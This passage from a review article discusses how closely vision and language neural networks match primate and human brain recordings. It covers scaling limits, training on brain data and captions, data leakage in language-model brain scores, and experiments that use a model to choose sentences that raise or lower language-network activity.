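| 10⁹ | 10²² | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 10¹² | 10²⁵ | 0.73 | 0.47 |

On the neural curve, 76 times as much computation halves the remaining distance to the limit, which is less than half of a perfect score. The behavioural curve's limit is a perfect score, but halving the remaining distance takes about 100,000 times as much computation. To reach a behavioural score of 0.9, a network would need roughly ten trillion times as much computation as one at C = 10⁶.

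Predicting perfect behavioural alignment is risky because it is hard to tell where a curve that is still rising will level off. For example, the curve 0.8 − 1.28C^−0.082 stays within 0.01 of the published one between C = 10³ and C = 10⁶, but it levels off at 0.8. Only very precise measurements in that range could distinguish the two, yet at C = 10¹² this curve gives 0.67 and the published one gives 0.73. The neural limit is more secure because the neural curve has already flattened by C = 10⁶. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that their formulas may not hold beyond the scales they tested.

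Behavioural alignment also rose closely with classification accuracy. This is partly expected, because a network has to recognise most objects before its remaining mistakes can resemble a primate's. But accuracy is almost unrelated to agreement with human odd-one-out choices, so this trend is no reason to expect larger networks to judge similarity as people do. Neural alignment rose with accuracy at first and then levelled off. Some researchers even argue that the most accurate networks are becoming worse models of IT.

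Adding training images improved neural alignment more than adding parameters (the adjustable weights in a network). With the full datasets, alignment was predicted to level off at 0.44 as networks grew larger. As images were added, it was predicted to level off at 0.46 for ImageNet and 0.48 for EcoSet. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that, to get the best alignment from a given amount of computation C, the number of images processed should grow as C^0.7 and the number of parameters as C^0.3. With ten times the computation, that means about five times as many images and twice as many parameters.

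Scale helped least in V1 and increasingly more through V2 and V4 to IT. Convolutional networks such as ResNets had fairly high neural scores before any training, and CORnet-S did especially well with few images. Transformers started lower and needed more data, but the architectures' scores converged as the training sets grew. Scores also levelled off when ResNets learned with SimCLR instead of labels, so the plateau isn't specific to classification.

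### More brain data

The 2026 study by Gokce and colleagues extended this work to eight datasets of macaque recordings and human fMRI, EEG and MEG. Neural alignment again rose with the amount of training, then levelled off in every dataset. The fitted curves also predicted the scores of larger ready-made networks that were not used to fit them. DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP reached similar scores despite large differences in size and training data.

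Gokce and colleagues then tried to get past the plateau by training networks on brain recordings. They first fitted a regression from a network's activations to the recordings and froze it. They then adjusted the network's own weights to improve the regression's predictions, alternating between brain data and ImageNet pictures so that the network would not forget how to classify. The quantity they minimised was

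L = λ₁L_ImageNet + λ₂L_neural

where L_ImageNet measures the classification errors, L_neural measures the errors in predicting the recordings, and the two constants set how much each counts.

Fine-tuning produced small gains. It raised the average score of ViT-S, a small vision transformer, from 0.529 to 0.535 and lowered its classification accuracy from 78.3% to 76.9%. A larger transformer, ViT-L, improved most, from 0.539 to 0.547. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-S gained little on most datasets, and their scores sometimes fell.

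The improvements did carry over to other datasets, however, typically raising scores by up to 0.01 or 0.02. Fine-tuning on the Natural Scenes Dataset improved predictions for one of the THINGS EEG datasets, which has different participants, photographs and recording methods, so the network can't have learned only the quirks of one experiment. Gains also kept growing with the amount of brain data, except for one noisy EEG dataset, where fine-tuning slightly lowered the score. The plateau therefore seems to reflect what networks learn from ordinary training more than a fixed limit of their architecture, although nobody has yet shown that brain data can take them far beyond it.

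*Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* (2026) describes networks trained only to predict fMRI responses in areas selective for faces, bodies, words and places, with no visual task. These networks predicted responses to new images about as well as leading networks trained on visual tasks, so prediction accuracy alone can't show which kind of training produces the more brain-like network.

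A third use of brain data is to fit the regression to more images while leaving the network unchanged. This produced the largest improvements in the 2026 scaling study. Scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of images. According to the fitted curves, scores would eventually approach 1.0 for THINGS fMRI, MEG and both EEG datasets, but level off at about 0.9 for the macaque THINGS recordings and 0.8 for the Natural Scenes Dataset.

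These gains aren't evidence of a more brain-like network, because every activation in the network stays the same. What improves is the estimate of the weights that connect the network to the brain. Suppose that 100 normally distributed features account for half of the variation in a recording site's responses and that the other half is unpredictable. An ordinary regression fitted to n images would explain, on average, about this share of the variation in new images:

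0.5 − 0.5 × 100/(n − 101)

With about 200 images, the expected score is zero, because errors in the 100 weights cancel out everything the features could have predicted. It rises to 0.45 with 1,100 images and to 0.495 with 10,100. Ridge regression reduces these errors but doesn't remove them.

A plateau in a study that uses a fixed number of images for fitting therefore depends partly on the fitting. The limit of 0.48 in the 2025 study describes what researchers could predict from current networks with that regression and those recordings, so it doesn't mean that the networks lack half of the information in visual cortex. A better fitting method can also raise scores without changing the network. When Gokce and colleagues replaced the ordinary regression with one that shared some parameters across participants, the average score over six datasets rose from 0.516 to 0.527.

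### Size, training time and kinds of image

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained eight versions of DINOv3, varying their size, the length of training and the kind of images they were trained on. They compared the networks with fMRI from the Natural Scenes Dataset and MEG from THINGS.

Besides linear predictivity, they used two measures of whether a network and the brain process images in a similar order. The spatial score is high if later layers best predict brain regions farther from V1. The temporal score is high if later layers best predict later MEG responses. A network could predict brain activity well overall and still score low on both.

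Four versions that differed in size learned from the same 1.7 billion images.

| Version | Parameters | Average correlation with fMRI |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

The correlations are low partly because they are averaged over many voxels and not corrected for noise. Every increase in size helped, as Raugel and colleagues emphasise, but the gains shrank from 0.005 to 0.004 to 0.002, even though each step multiplied the number of parameters by about four. Gokce and Schrimpf found the same pattern of diminishing returns. Size mattered more in the prefrontal areas, which neither scaling study tested, than in V1 and V2.

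Most of the similarity to the brain appeared early in training. The largest version, with seven billion parameters, reached half of its final score for predicting brain activity about 2% of the way through training. Scores rose first for early visual areas and last for prefrontal areas. Across regions, the time needed to reach half the final score correlated at 0.91 with distance from V1.

Raugel and colleagues see a parallel with child development, since the areas that the network matched last also expand the most between infancy and adulthood (a correlation of 0.88). These areas are also thicker and have less myelin, the insulation that speeds up signals between neurons. These correlations don't show that a child's visual system learns in the same order for the same reasons, because they come from a small set of regions and all of these properties change together between the back and the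 front of the brain.

To test the effect of image type, Raugel and colleagues trained three otherwise identical networks, one on ordinary photographs, one on satellite images, and one on microscope images of cells. Each network was trained on ten million images. Training improved all three scores in every network, but ordinary photographs gave the best results, even in V1. Since the number of images was the same, the difference must come from their content.

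Other comparisons favour broad collections of ordinary pictures. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* (2021) compared versions of ResNet-50 trained on different image sets. Those trained on varied photographs predicted brain responses better than one trained only on faces. In the study by Gokce and Schrimpf, networks trained on photographs of places had lower neural scores than the general trend predicted, and training on handwritten digits hardly helped. The evidence that training images matter is thus strongest when the alternatives are very narrow or very unlike what people normally see. The predicted limits for ImageNet and EcoSet, two broad collections of photographs, differed by only 0.02.

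### Does language help?

Networks that learn from captions often predict activity in high-level visual areas well. This could be because the brain organises scenes in a way that resembles language, or because captions contain more information about a picture than category labels do. Image-text networks such as CLIP also have enormous training sets, so their success alone doesn't show that captions are the cause.

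Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, first predicted fMRI responses to photographs from text alone. They took the five captions that people had written for each photograph in the Natural Scenes Dataset, passed them through MPNet, a language model that represents whole sentences, and averaged the five representations. These averages predicted responses across the higher visual areas. The predictions matched the responses nearly as well as one participant's responses matched the average of the others'.

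They then removed information from the captions to find out what mattered. Object lists, nouns alone, and verbs alone all predicted the brain data less well than full captions. The exception was early visual cortex, where nouns did about as well as full captions. Averaging separate representations of all the words in a caption also worked less well than representing the caption as a whole.

Grammar doesn't seem to explain the advantage of whole captions. When Doerig and colleagues scrambled the word order, MPNet's representations hardly changed (the scrambled and original versions had a correlation of 0.91), and they matched the brain about as well. The captions were simple enough that the model could probably work out their meaning in any order, since a scrambled caption like "Road a dirt car driving is a on" has only one sensible reading.

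The strongest evidence comes from two sets of vision networks that Doerig and colleagues trained on the same 48,000 photographs. One set learned to produce MPNet's representation of each picture's captions, and the other learned to list the objects in the picture. Both sets had the same recurrent convolutional architecture and random starting weights. The caption-trained networks matched higher visual areas better than the object-trained networks did, as measured by RSA, and the result held with ResNet-50. Because both sets were trained on the same images, differences in the number or quality of images can't explain the advantage.

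The caption-trained networks also contained nearly as much information about object categories as the networks trained on categories, while the category-trained networks had lost much of what the captions described. The caption-trained networks matched the brain better than the caption representations they had learned to produce. Doerig and colleagues suggest that the networks kept visual details, such as object positions, that the captions left out.

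The caption-trained networks scored higher than the 13 other networks in nearly every comparison, even against CLIP, which was trained on hundreds of millions of pictures. But these scores came from RSA, so, as with human similarity judgments, CLIP's lower score may reflect how it weights its information more than what information it has. The small number of photographs also somewhat understates the training data behind the caption-trained networks, because MPNet, which supplied their training targets, had already learned from a vast amount of text.

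RSA may also explain why the objective mattered more here than in some other studies. The networks that Mehta and Bonner trained on eight broad classes did well in higher visual areas by RSA but had no clear advantage by linear predictivity. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* (2024) also used RSA, and found that fine-tuning a network towards animals raised its correlation with a high-level visual area from 0.08 to 0.18, while fine-tuning it towards objects raised the correlation to 0.11. The objective may have more effect on which features a network emphasises than on which features a regression can find in it.

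Bavaresco and colleagues studied what makes a caption useful by comparing human-written captions with captions from five image-text models for 906 photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset. They represented each caption with five language models trained only on text, and tested these representations on brain areas selective for faces, bodies and places.

The machine-written captions generally predicted brain responses better than a single human caption did. Most of the best ones were longer, at around 30 words instead of 11, and gave more visual detail. One model's captions were as short as the human ones and still did slightly better, so detail isn't the whole explanation. The human captions, written by crowdworkers, were less fluent. Averaging the representations of five human captions, as Doerig and colleagues had done, made them predict brain responses about as well as a single machine-written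 caption.

The choice of language model had a more consistent effect. Models specially trained to represent the meaning of whole passages did better than models trained to predict the next word, such as Llama 3.1. This suggests that predicting text isn't what makes a representation useful here. MPNet was trained similarly to the passage models. The version that Doerig and colleagues used had also learned to give similar representations to different captions of the same photograph, so the similarities it assigned to sentences were based partly on how people described the same scenes.

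The best caption representations predicted brain responses almost as well as the features of vision networks did. By RSA, the two performed about equally well, but both accounted for less than half of the explainable variation. More detailed captions didn't always help. When Bavaresco and colleagues used one of their two best language models, most of the machine-written captions matched place-selective areas less well by RSA than the human-written ones did.

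Some captions matched human similarity judgments better than every vision network did. The judgments came from the same eight participants, who arranged 100 of the photographs on a screen. Captions may do better here because people can judge scenes by what is happening in them as well as by how they look.

The results suggest that richer information matters more than language itself. With the same photographs, a network matches visual cortex better when it learns about the whole scene instead of a list of objects, and captions are a convenient source of that information. Grammar appears to matter little, and DINO, which learns without any text, predicts brain responses about as well as CLIP does. But researchers haven't yet compared captions with equally detailed scene information that doesn't come from language, so they can't rule out that language itself contributes something.

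Both caption studies also used the same fMRI recordings, in which people had to remember whether they had seen each picture before. Doerig and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have silently described the pictures, which would make their brain activity resemble captions. They suggest applying the method to macaques. If captions predicted activity in macaque visual cortex equally well, silent description could not be the reason.

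### Learning from video

Animals learn from a moving world, and some networks now learn similarly, by predicting parts of a video. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a transformer on pairs of frames less than half a second apart. Given the whole first frame and a tenth of the second frame, it had to predict the rest. It had to use the first frame to infer what the objects looked like, and the few visible patches of the second to infer how the objects or the camera had moved.

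One version learned from 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 children, aged about five months to five years. Aw and colleagues tested how well it predicted human fMRI responses from the Natural Scenes Dataset and the macaque THINGS recordings. Its predictions for V1 approached the noise ceiling early in training, while those for higher areas improved more slowly. Early layers matched early areas, and deeper layers matched later ones. DINOv3, trained on still photographs, had already shown both patterns, so neither requires video.

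V-JEPA2, another video network, also fills in missing parts of videos, but it predicts a representation of them instead of their pixels. When Aw and colleagues trained it on the children's videos instead of its usual data, its best scores in higher visual areas fell by 10.4% on average. Their own network's scores fell by only 2.1%, or 1.5% in a larger version, relative to training on its usual, more varied videos. V-JEPA2's drop was smallest in V1 (3.4%) and largest in the highest ventral areas (16.2%). How much a child's limited visual experience lowers a network's scores thus depends on how the network learns, but these figures compare each network with its own usual score, so they don't show which network is closer to the brain.

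This study used brain responses to still pictures, so it can't show whether learning from video helps a network match the brain's responses to movement. Gokce and colleagues, whose datasets have the same limitation, cite earlier work in which video networks predicted activity in motion-selective areas better than image networks did.

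## How well do language models predict activity in the brain's language areas, and why?

Vision researchers can show separate photographs in random order, but words arrive in sequence and each depends on the ones before it. This makes it harder to align a language model with brain recordings and easier to get a high score for the wrong reason.

### Matching words to a slow signal

Researchers feed a model the preceding text along with each word to give it the context a listener has. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (Kolling and Toneva, 2026) gave LLaMA2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, between 256 and 512 preceding words, and used layer 15 of 32 because middle layers usually predict brain activity best. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) credits the finding about middle layers to *Brains and algorithms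 partially converge in natural language processing* (Caucheteux and King, 2022), which analysed 102 people's responses to 400 isolated sentences.

People hear two or three words a second, but the fMRI signal rises and falls over several seconds, so each measurement mixes the effects of many words. Kolling and Toneva therefore predicted each measurement from the words at four earlier moments:

ŷ(t) = w₁ · z(t − 2) + w₂ · z(t − 4) + w₃ · z(t − 6) + w₄ · z(t − 8)

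Here z(t) is the model's representation of the words around time t, in seconds, and each w is a separate list of weights, so the regression can fit a different delay for each voxel. Electrocorticography (ECoG) avoids the lag by recording from electrodes on the surface of the brain, but researchers can use it only in patients who already need the electrodes, usually because of epilepsy.

Brain signals also drift slowly, so neighbouring measurements resemble each other whatever the words are. Suppose people read passages of four sentences, and 40% of the variance in a voxel's responses is a drift shared by all four sentences in a passage. The rest is unpredictable. If researchers divide the sentences at random into training and test sets, a test sentence may have its three neighbours in the training set. The average response to those three then explains this share of the variance in the response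 to the fourth:

0.4² / (0.4 + 0.6/3) = 0.27

This method reaches a correlation of 0.52 without any information about language. It explains nothing when each passage is kept entirely in the training set or the test set. A regression on a language model's activations can likewise benefit when passages are split between the two sets, because the model's representations of sentences from the same passage are also similar.

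### Scores near the ceiling

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021), the most influential comparison, tested 43 models on three sets of recordings from the language network.

| Dataset | Method | People | Material | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira | fMRI | 10 | 627 sentences, read in short passages | 0.32 |
| Fedorenko | ECoG | 5 | 52 sentences of eight words, read word by word | 0.17 |
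| Blank | fMRI | 5 | Spoken stories of about five minutes each | 0.20 |

The models ranged from GloVe, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers, to transformers, whose representation of a word changes with its context. GPT2-XL, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word, did best overall. It reached close to 100% of the noise ceiling on the Pereira and Fedorenko datasets and 32% on the Blank dataset.

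The scores close to 100% are percentages of very low ceilings, so the models still explain little of the variance in the measured responses. At a ceiling of 0.32, a perfect score means that predicted and measured responses correlate at 0.32, which is about 10% of the variance. For the stories, a score of 32% with a ceiling of 0.20 is a correlation of 0.064, or 0.4% of the variance. Schrimpf and colleagues point out that recordings from monkey IT have a ceiling of 0.82. They estimated their own ceilings with the Brain-Score procedure, which tends to underestimate them.

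Models that were better at predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles also had higher brain scores (a correlation of 0.44). Performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another, did not predict brain scores. Models that were better at next-word prediction were also better at predicting how long people spent reading each word (a correlation of 0.67). Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain's language system is probably optimised for prediction too.

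A correlation of 0.44 accounts for only 19% of the variation in brain scores between models, and it wasn't statistically significant for the ECoG data alone. The models were also ready-made, so they differed in size, design and training text as well as in how well they predicted words.

More surprisingly, models with random weights also predicted brain activity well. Untrained GPT2-XL averaged about 51% of the ceiling across the three datasets, and training raised the models' scores by an average of 53%. Models that scored well before training also tended to score well after it (a correlation of 0.74). Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the transformer's architecture already resembles something in the brain. To test whether a large number of features was enough, they gave each word a random list of numbers as long as GPT2-XL's. These random lists scored below 15%.

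### Does the brain predict the next word?

In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) looked for prediction in the brain more directly. They recorded ECoG from nine patients listening to a 30-minute podcast. Fifty other people guessed each of the transcript's 5,113 words from the words before it. They were right 28% of the time, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". The probability GPT-2 gave each word correlated at 0.79 with how often people guessed it, and GPT-2's most probable word was also the most common human guess about half the time.

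Goldstein and colleagues then tried to predict the ECoG signal from the GloVe vector of each word. The predictions were most accurate 150 to 200 milliseconds after the word began, but they were above chance as early as 800 milliseconds before it began.

A word's vector can predict brain activity before the word begins, but this doesn't by itself show that the brain was predicting the word. Words depend on their neighbours, so the next word also carries information about the words just heard. After "United", for example, the next word is often "States". Even random vectors, one for each distinct word, predicted the signal before the word began. Goldstein and colleagues found that they could still predict the signal this early after removing word pairs that occurred more than once. Adding the upcoming word's vector also improved predictions that already used the previous word's vector. These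 controls deal with adjacent words but not with longer context.

The most informative comparison used words that GPT-2 predicted incorrectly. Before such a word began, brain activity matched the word GPT-2 had predicted, and afterwards it matched the word the person heard. This would be expected if the brain makes similar predictions, but a brain that kept track of the recent context without predicting anything could produce some of the same result. GPT-2 calculates its predictions from the preceding words, so even an incorrect prediction carries information about what the listener has just heard.

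Activity after a word began also rose with its surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is:

surprisal = −log₂ p(word | preceding words)

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits. The effect of surprisal on brain activity peaked about 400 milliseconds after the word began. This effect would be expected if the brain predicts upcoming words, but also if unexpected words are simply harder to fit into the sentence.

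Including context improved the predictions. GPT-2's representations, which depend on the preceding words, predicted activity at 208 electrodes in the left hemisphere, including 71 where GloVe had failed. When Goldstein and colleagues swapped the representations of different occurrences of the same word, such as "monkey" early and late in the podcast, the predictions became substantially worse. A later study, *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, compared all the layers of GPT2-XL and Llama 2 with ECoG recorded during the same podcast and found that the order of the layers corresponded to the order of the brain's responses over time.

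### How much of the score was leakage?

Schrimpf and colleagues divided the sentences at random. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same recordings in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* and found that the random split badly distorted the results for Pereira, the dataset the 2021 study gave the most weight.

One set of features recorded only which passage a sentence came from and which sentences were near it, so it contained no information about language. When the data were randomly split into training and test sets, these features predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did. They also accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one of Pereira's two experiments, and 62.7% in the other.

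When Feghhi and colleagues kept whole passages together, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers nearly reversed. The middle layers now scored highest, whereas with random splits they had scored lowest and the early and late layers highest. The layer scores from the two kinds of split had a correlation of −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. Leakage had therefore changed which layers looked most like the brain, as well as raising the scores.

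Two simple features, a sentence's length and its position in the passage, also explained the success of untrained models. These features predicted the Pereira data better alone than combined with untrained GPT2-XL. After correction for multiple tests, adding the untrained model made no significant difference to the predictions for any voxel.

An untrained model's activations happen to reflect both a sentence's position in its passage and its length. GPT-2 adds a different list of numbers to its input at each position in the text, so even with random weights, sentences at the same position in their passages have similar representations. Its layers also tend to shift activations slightly above zero. Feghhi and colleagues summed the activations for all the words in a sentence, so longer sentences had larger totals. Schrimpf and colleagues had used random word vectors as a control, but these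 contained no information about position, so they couldn't reveal this problem.

Sentence length, position and fixed word vectors explained most of the trained model's score. Vectors for the particular sense of each word and representations of sentence structure explained a little more. So the trained model captured something about language, but much less than a score near 100% suggests. The detailed breakdown covers only one dataset, in which people read short passages, and mostly one model. Feghhi and colleagues did repeat the analysis of trained models with a second model, RoBERTa.

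In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues also found that few word pairs appeared in both the training and the test sentences, and that RSA, which needs no fitting, gave similar results. These checks do not answer the criticisms, because neither controls for slow drift. Sentences from the same passage can still look alike in both the model's and the brain's dissimilarity tables for reasons unrelated to language.

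Experiments that prevent leakage between training and test data give better answers. Kolling and Toneva fitted their regression to nine stories and tested it on another. Guo and colleagues held out a whole scanning run at a time. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, used separate sentences in a shuffled order and averaged the responses to three presentations of each. Language models still predicted brain activity in all three studies, so leakage can't be the whole explanation. But the amount they predict can be small. LLaMA2-7B explained an average of 3.9% of the variance in Kolling and Toneva's selected voxels across the whole brain.

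A model can predict some brain activity from word rate, the number of words a person hears during each fMRI measurement, without representing what the words mean. When researchers add up word representations over two seconds of speech, faster speech gives larger totals, and brain activity also varies with word rate. Testing the model on held-out stories doesn't remove this effect.

### General features and word meaning

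If a language model predicts brain activity because the model and the brain both learned to predict words, models that are better at predicting words should match brain activity better. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth propose instead that a model learning to predict words discovers features that are useful for many purposes, such as what a word means and how it relates to its neighbours. The brain may use the same features without having learned them through prediction. The correlation of 0.44 between next-word prediction and brain scores fits either explanation, because models that are better at predicting words are also likely to have better general features.

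Comparing the layers of a single model is one way to separate the two. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) used fMRI recordings of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English or French. Neither surprisal nor intrinsic dimension, a measure of how many independent directions a layer's representations vary along, followed the same pattern across layers as the brain scores. The study concludes that brain scores mainly reflect stable information about word meaning and are weaker evidence of shared computation than many researchers assume.

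The result for intrinsic dimension conflicts with *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (Nakagi, Chiba and Kishino, 2026), which analysed fMRI from seven Japanese speakers holding conversations in the scanner. The layers with the highest intrinsic dimension tended to predict brain activity best, both when people spoke and when they listened, as long as the model received at least four seconds of earlier dialogue. The studies differ in language, models and task, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict. A correlation across layers can't show that a higher dimension causes a better match, because many other properties change from layer to layer.

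Kolling and Toneva measured how much of a model's score comes from meaning that people can name. They described each word in a story by 65 properties, such as whether it involves a face, a path, music or something unpleasant. Four language models rated the words in context, and the ratings agreed well with those of 921 people. Kolling and Toneva then predicted fMRI responses from LLaMA2-7B alone, from the 65 properties alone, and from both together. The variance that the two share is

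shared = r²(LLaMA) + r²(properties) − r²(both)

The values were 0.039 for LLaMA2-7B, 0.028 for the properties and 0.039 for both together, so the shared part is 0.028, or 71% of everything LLaMA2-7B explained. The model explained almost everything that the properties did. The remaining 29% may come partly from the model's longer context, since the ratings were based on only ten words.

This is good evidence that meaning accounts for much of the match. But both sets of features also vary with the number of words spoken, so some of the overlap could reflect word rate rather than meaning.

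A study by Carina Kauf and colleagues (2024), which Guo and colleagues cite, also found that the similarity between language models and the brain comes mostly from word meaning. Fixed word vectors made a large contribution in Feghhi and colleagues' analysis too. Together, these results suggest that fMRI scores depend mostly on which words a passage contains and only slightly on how they fit together. Goldstein and colleagues' swapping experiment shows that context also contributes. Context may matter more in ECoG, which can follow single words, than in fMRI, which blends several words into each measurement.

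### Separating difficulty from content

Thousands of activations can predict a brain area's responses well without showing what the area responds to. Lepori and colleagues tried to find out by predicting fMRI responses from features that people can interpret. Eight people listened to 200 varied sentences in a high-resolution scanner. The researchers ran the same sentences through Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and used a sparse autoencoder to turn its activations into about 32,000 features. They added each sentence's average surprisal as a separate predictor.

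The sparse features predicted brain activity about as well as the original activations did. In voxels that respond most to difficult sentences, surprisal alone predicted activity just as well as the model's thousands of features. The features improved predictions considerably in voxels that respond to concrete or abstract content. For example, a feature for places and scenery lowered the predicted response of nearly all the voxels that respond more to abstract sentences.

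The language network showed a similar division. Surprisal alone predicted activity fairly well in its frontal areas, and adding the model's features did not significantly improve predictions in one of them, the middle frontal gyrus. In the temporal areas, the features clearly improved predictions. Two other fMRI datasets, one with sentences and one with stories, showed the same pattern. A single score for the whole language network therefore mixes at least two things, how hard a sentence is to process and what it is about.

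The autoencoder learned its features in order, from the most general to the most specific. The features that predicted the language network came disproportionately from the first 128, which make up 0.4% of the total. This fits Antonello and Huth's account, since the brain and the model seem to share broad features more than fine details. But Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that fMRI might miss finer features even if the brain has them, because each voxel combines the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons.

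Some of the most useful features tracked the number of tokens, the word fragments a model takes as input. All the sentences had the same number of words, so a high token count meant the sentence contained rare words that the model split into several tokens. So a simple property of the text can affect the results even in a study designed to find meaningful features.

### Size, training and language

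Kolling and Toneva cite Antonello and colleagues (2023), who found that larger and better language models generally predict fMRI responses better. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that models with 13 or 14 billion parameters were not consistently better predictors than models with about 7 billion. The two results are compatible if scores rise slowly with size, because doubling the number of parameters would then make little difference.

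More training doesn't seem to help indefinitely either. *From language to cognition* (Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) compared models with the language network at successive points in training. Alignment rose while the models learned the rules and patterns of language, then levelled off while their knowledge and reasoning continued to improve. Guo and colleagues cite this work to support the view that the language network mainly represents linguistic form. That view is hard to reconcile with the evidence for word meaning, but the timing alone can't separate form from meaning, because a model probably learns grammar and common word meanings over much the same period.

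The language of the training text makes a large difference. Guo and colleagues used fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. They compared LLaMA-2-7B, whose training text was about 90% English, with Baichuan2-7B, a model of the same size and architecture whose training text was about 55% Chinese. The table shows scores for both models and for XLM-R, a smaller multilingual model, as fractions of the noise ceiling.

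| Model | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| XLM-R | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The English-trained model predicted brain activity best in English listeners and worst in Chinese ones, while the Chinese-trained model did far better on Chinese listeners than on the others. This is some of the best evidence that confounds don't fully explain how well models predict brain activity. Both models received the same stories, so word timing and sentence length can't account for the reversal. The models may still differ in how many tokens they split words into.

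Guo and colleagues also report that as the grammatical distance between languages grew, scores fell more steeply in the inferior frontal gyrus, an area associated with syntax, than in posterior temporal cortex, which they associate with word meaning. That finding is much less secure because it depends on only three languages, each recorded by a different laboratory.

Cui and colleagues used recordings from the same story to test which parts of a model are necessary for predicting brain activity. In six multilingual models, they set to zero the 1% of parameters that mattered most across all three languages. The correlation between predicted and measured brain activity fell by 60%, but the change also destroyed the models' ability to use language. In one model, perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word, rose from 6.75 to nearly 3.8 million. Damage that severe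 would probably lower the correlation whatever the match depends on, so the drop doesn't show that a small core of parameters is responsible for the match. The survival of about 40% of the correlation is more surprising. Some of that may come from properties like word rate that don't require a working language model.

When Cui and colleagues instead removed the parameters that mattered most for a single language, the models kept most of their abilities, and their predictions of brain activity worsened mainly for native speakers of that language. This result agrees with the reversal between LLaMA-2 and Baichuan2 and is more informative because the models still worked.

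Other kinds of training may change which brain areas a model matches without changing its overall score. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted or fine-tuned models to specialise in areas such as numbers, space or social life. In all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, the specialised versions tended to predict the matching brain regions better than the other versions, and 12 of the results were individually significant. Most of these regions lie outside the language network. Average prediction accuracy over the brain hardly changed, so reporting only the average would have hidden the effect. Sourati and colleagues also note that earlier studies disagree about whether training a model to follow instructions makes it more brain-like.

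### The L-PACT reanalysis

The most sceptical result comes from Jia (2026), *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*. Jia's test, L-PACT, has four requirements. The model's features must predict brain activity better than strict controls do. The model's pattern of relations to different brain areas must resemble those areas' relations to one another. Removing one kind of information from the model, such as surprisal or sentence boundaries, must worsen the matching predictions more than others. The score must also be high enough relative to the agreement between brain recordings.

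The final decision multiplies the results:

G = g₁ × g₂ × g₃ × g₄ × c × ρ

Each g is 1 if the comparison meets that requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The term c is 1 only if the result also holds under the strictest controls, and ρ is 1 only if the result replicates across recording runs. A single failure makes G zero, however good the rest of the evidence is.

The controls included random features with the same number of dimensions, random features that drift slowly over time, and the model's features shifted to the wrong moments in the story. Jia applied the test to 146 combinations of model features and brain data, and none met any of the four requirements. Looser rules would have produced many apparent successes. For example, 196 of 414 prediction tests beat a simple baseline, but all 196 did worse than a stricter control.

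This shows how easily an analysis can produce a positive result by counting any score above a weak baseline. But it isn't strong evidence against a match between language models and the brain, because the models hardly predicted these recordings. Only 35 of the 414 prediction tests had a correlation above zero. Researchers such as Kolling and Toneva try to explain successful predictions. Jia's analysis mostly used predictions that had failed, so it provides little evidence about why others succeed.

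The data were also limited. Jia reanalysed processed recordings and stored model features rather than starting from the raw data. Of the 146 combinations, 134 came from a single MEG dataset, and Jia could use only one of its 84 recording runs to compare relations between brain areas. The six models were small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Jia also acknowledges that strict controls can remove real effects of language along with the confounds.

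Jia checked that the test can detect a real match. Artificial data with a known signal passed all four requirements. In the Brain Treebank dataset, a brain recording from one run passed the test of relations when used in place of the model. In a dataset of people listening to a podcast, one person's brain recording failed that test as a model of another's, so a language model's failure on it with those recordings means little. Jia describes the conclusion as a limit on what prediction scores can show, not a verdict on all language models.

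### Choosing sentences to raise or lower activity

Nearly all of this evidence is correlational. Researchers collect brain responses to a fixed set of sentences and then look for models that predict them. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Greta Tuckute and colleagues (2024) instead used a model to choose the sentences. They fitted a regression to predict the size of the language network's response to each sentence from a GPT model's activations. They then used the regression to find new sentences that should produce unusually strong or weak responses, and had new participants read them. The sentences raised and lowered activity in the language network as predicted.

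This is harder to achieve than a high score on held-out data. Leakage can't explain the result, because both the sentences and the people were new. The researchers also had to choose the sentences before they knew the responses, so they couldn't have found the pattern by trying many analyses afterward. The experiment is also causal in one respect, because changing the sentences changed the brain activity.

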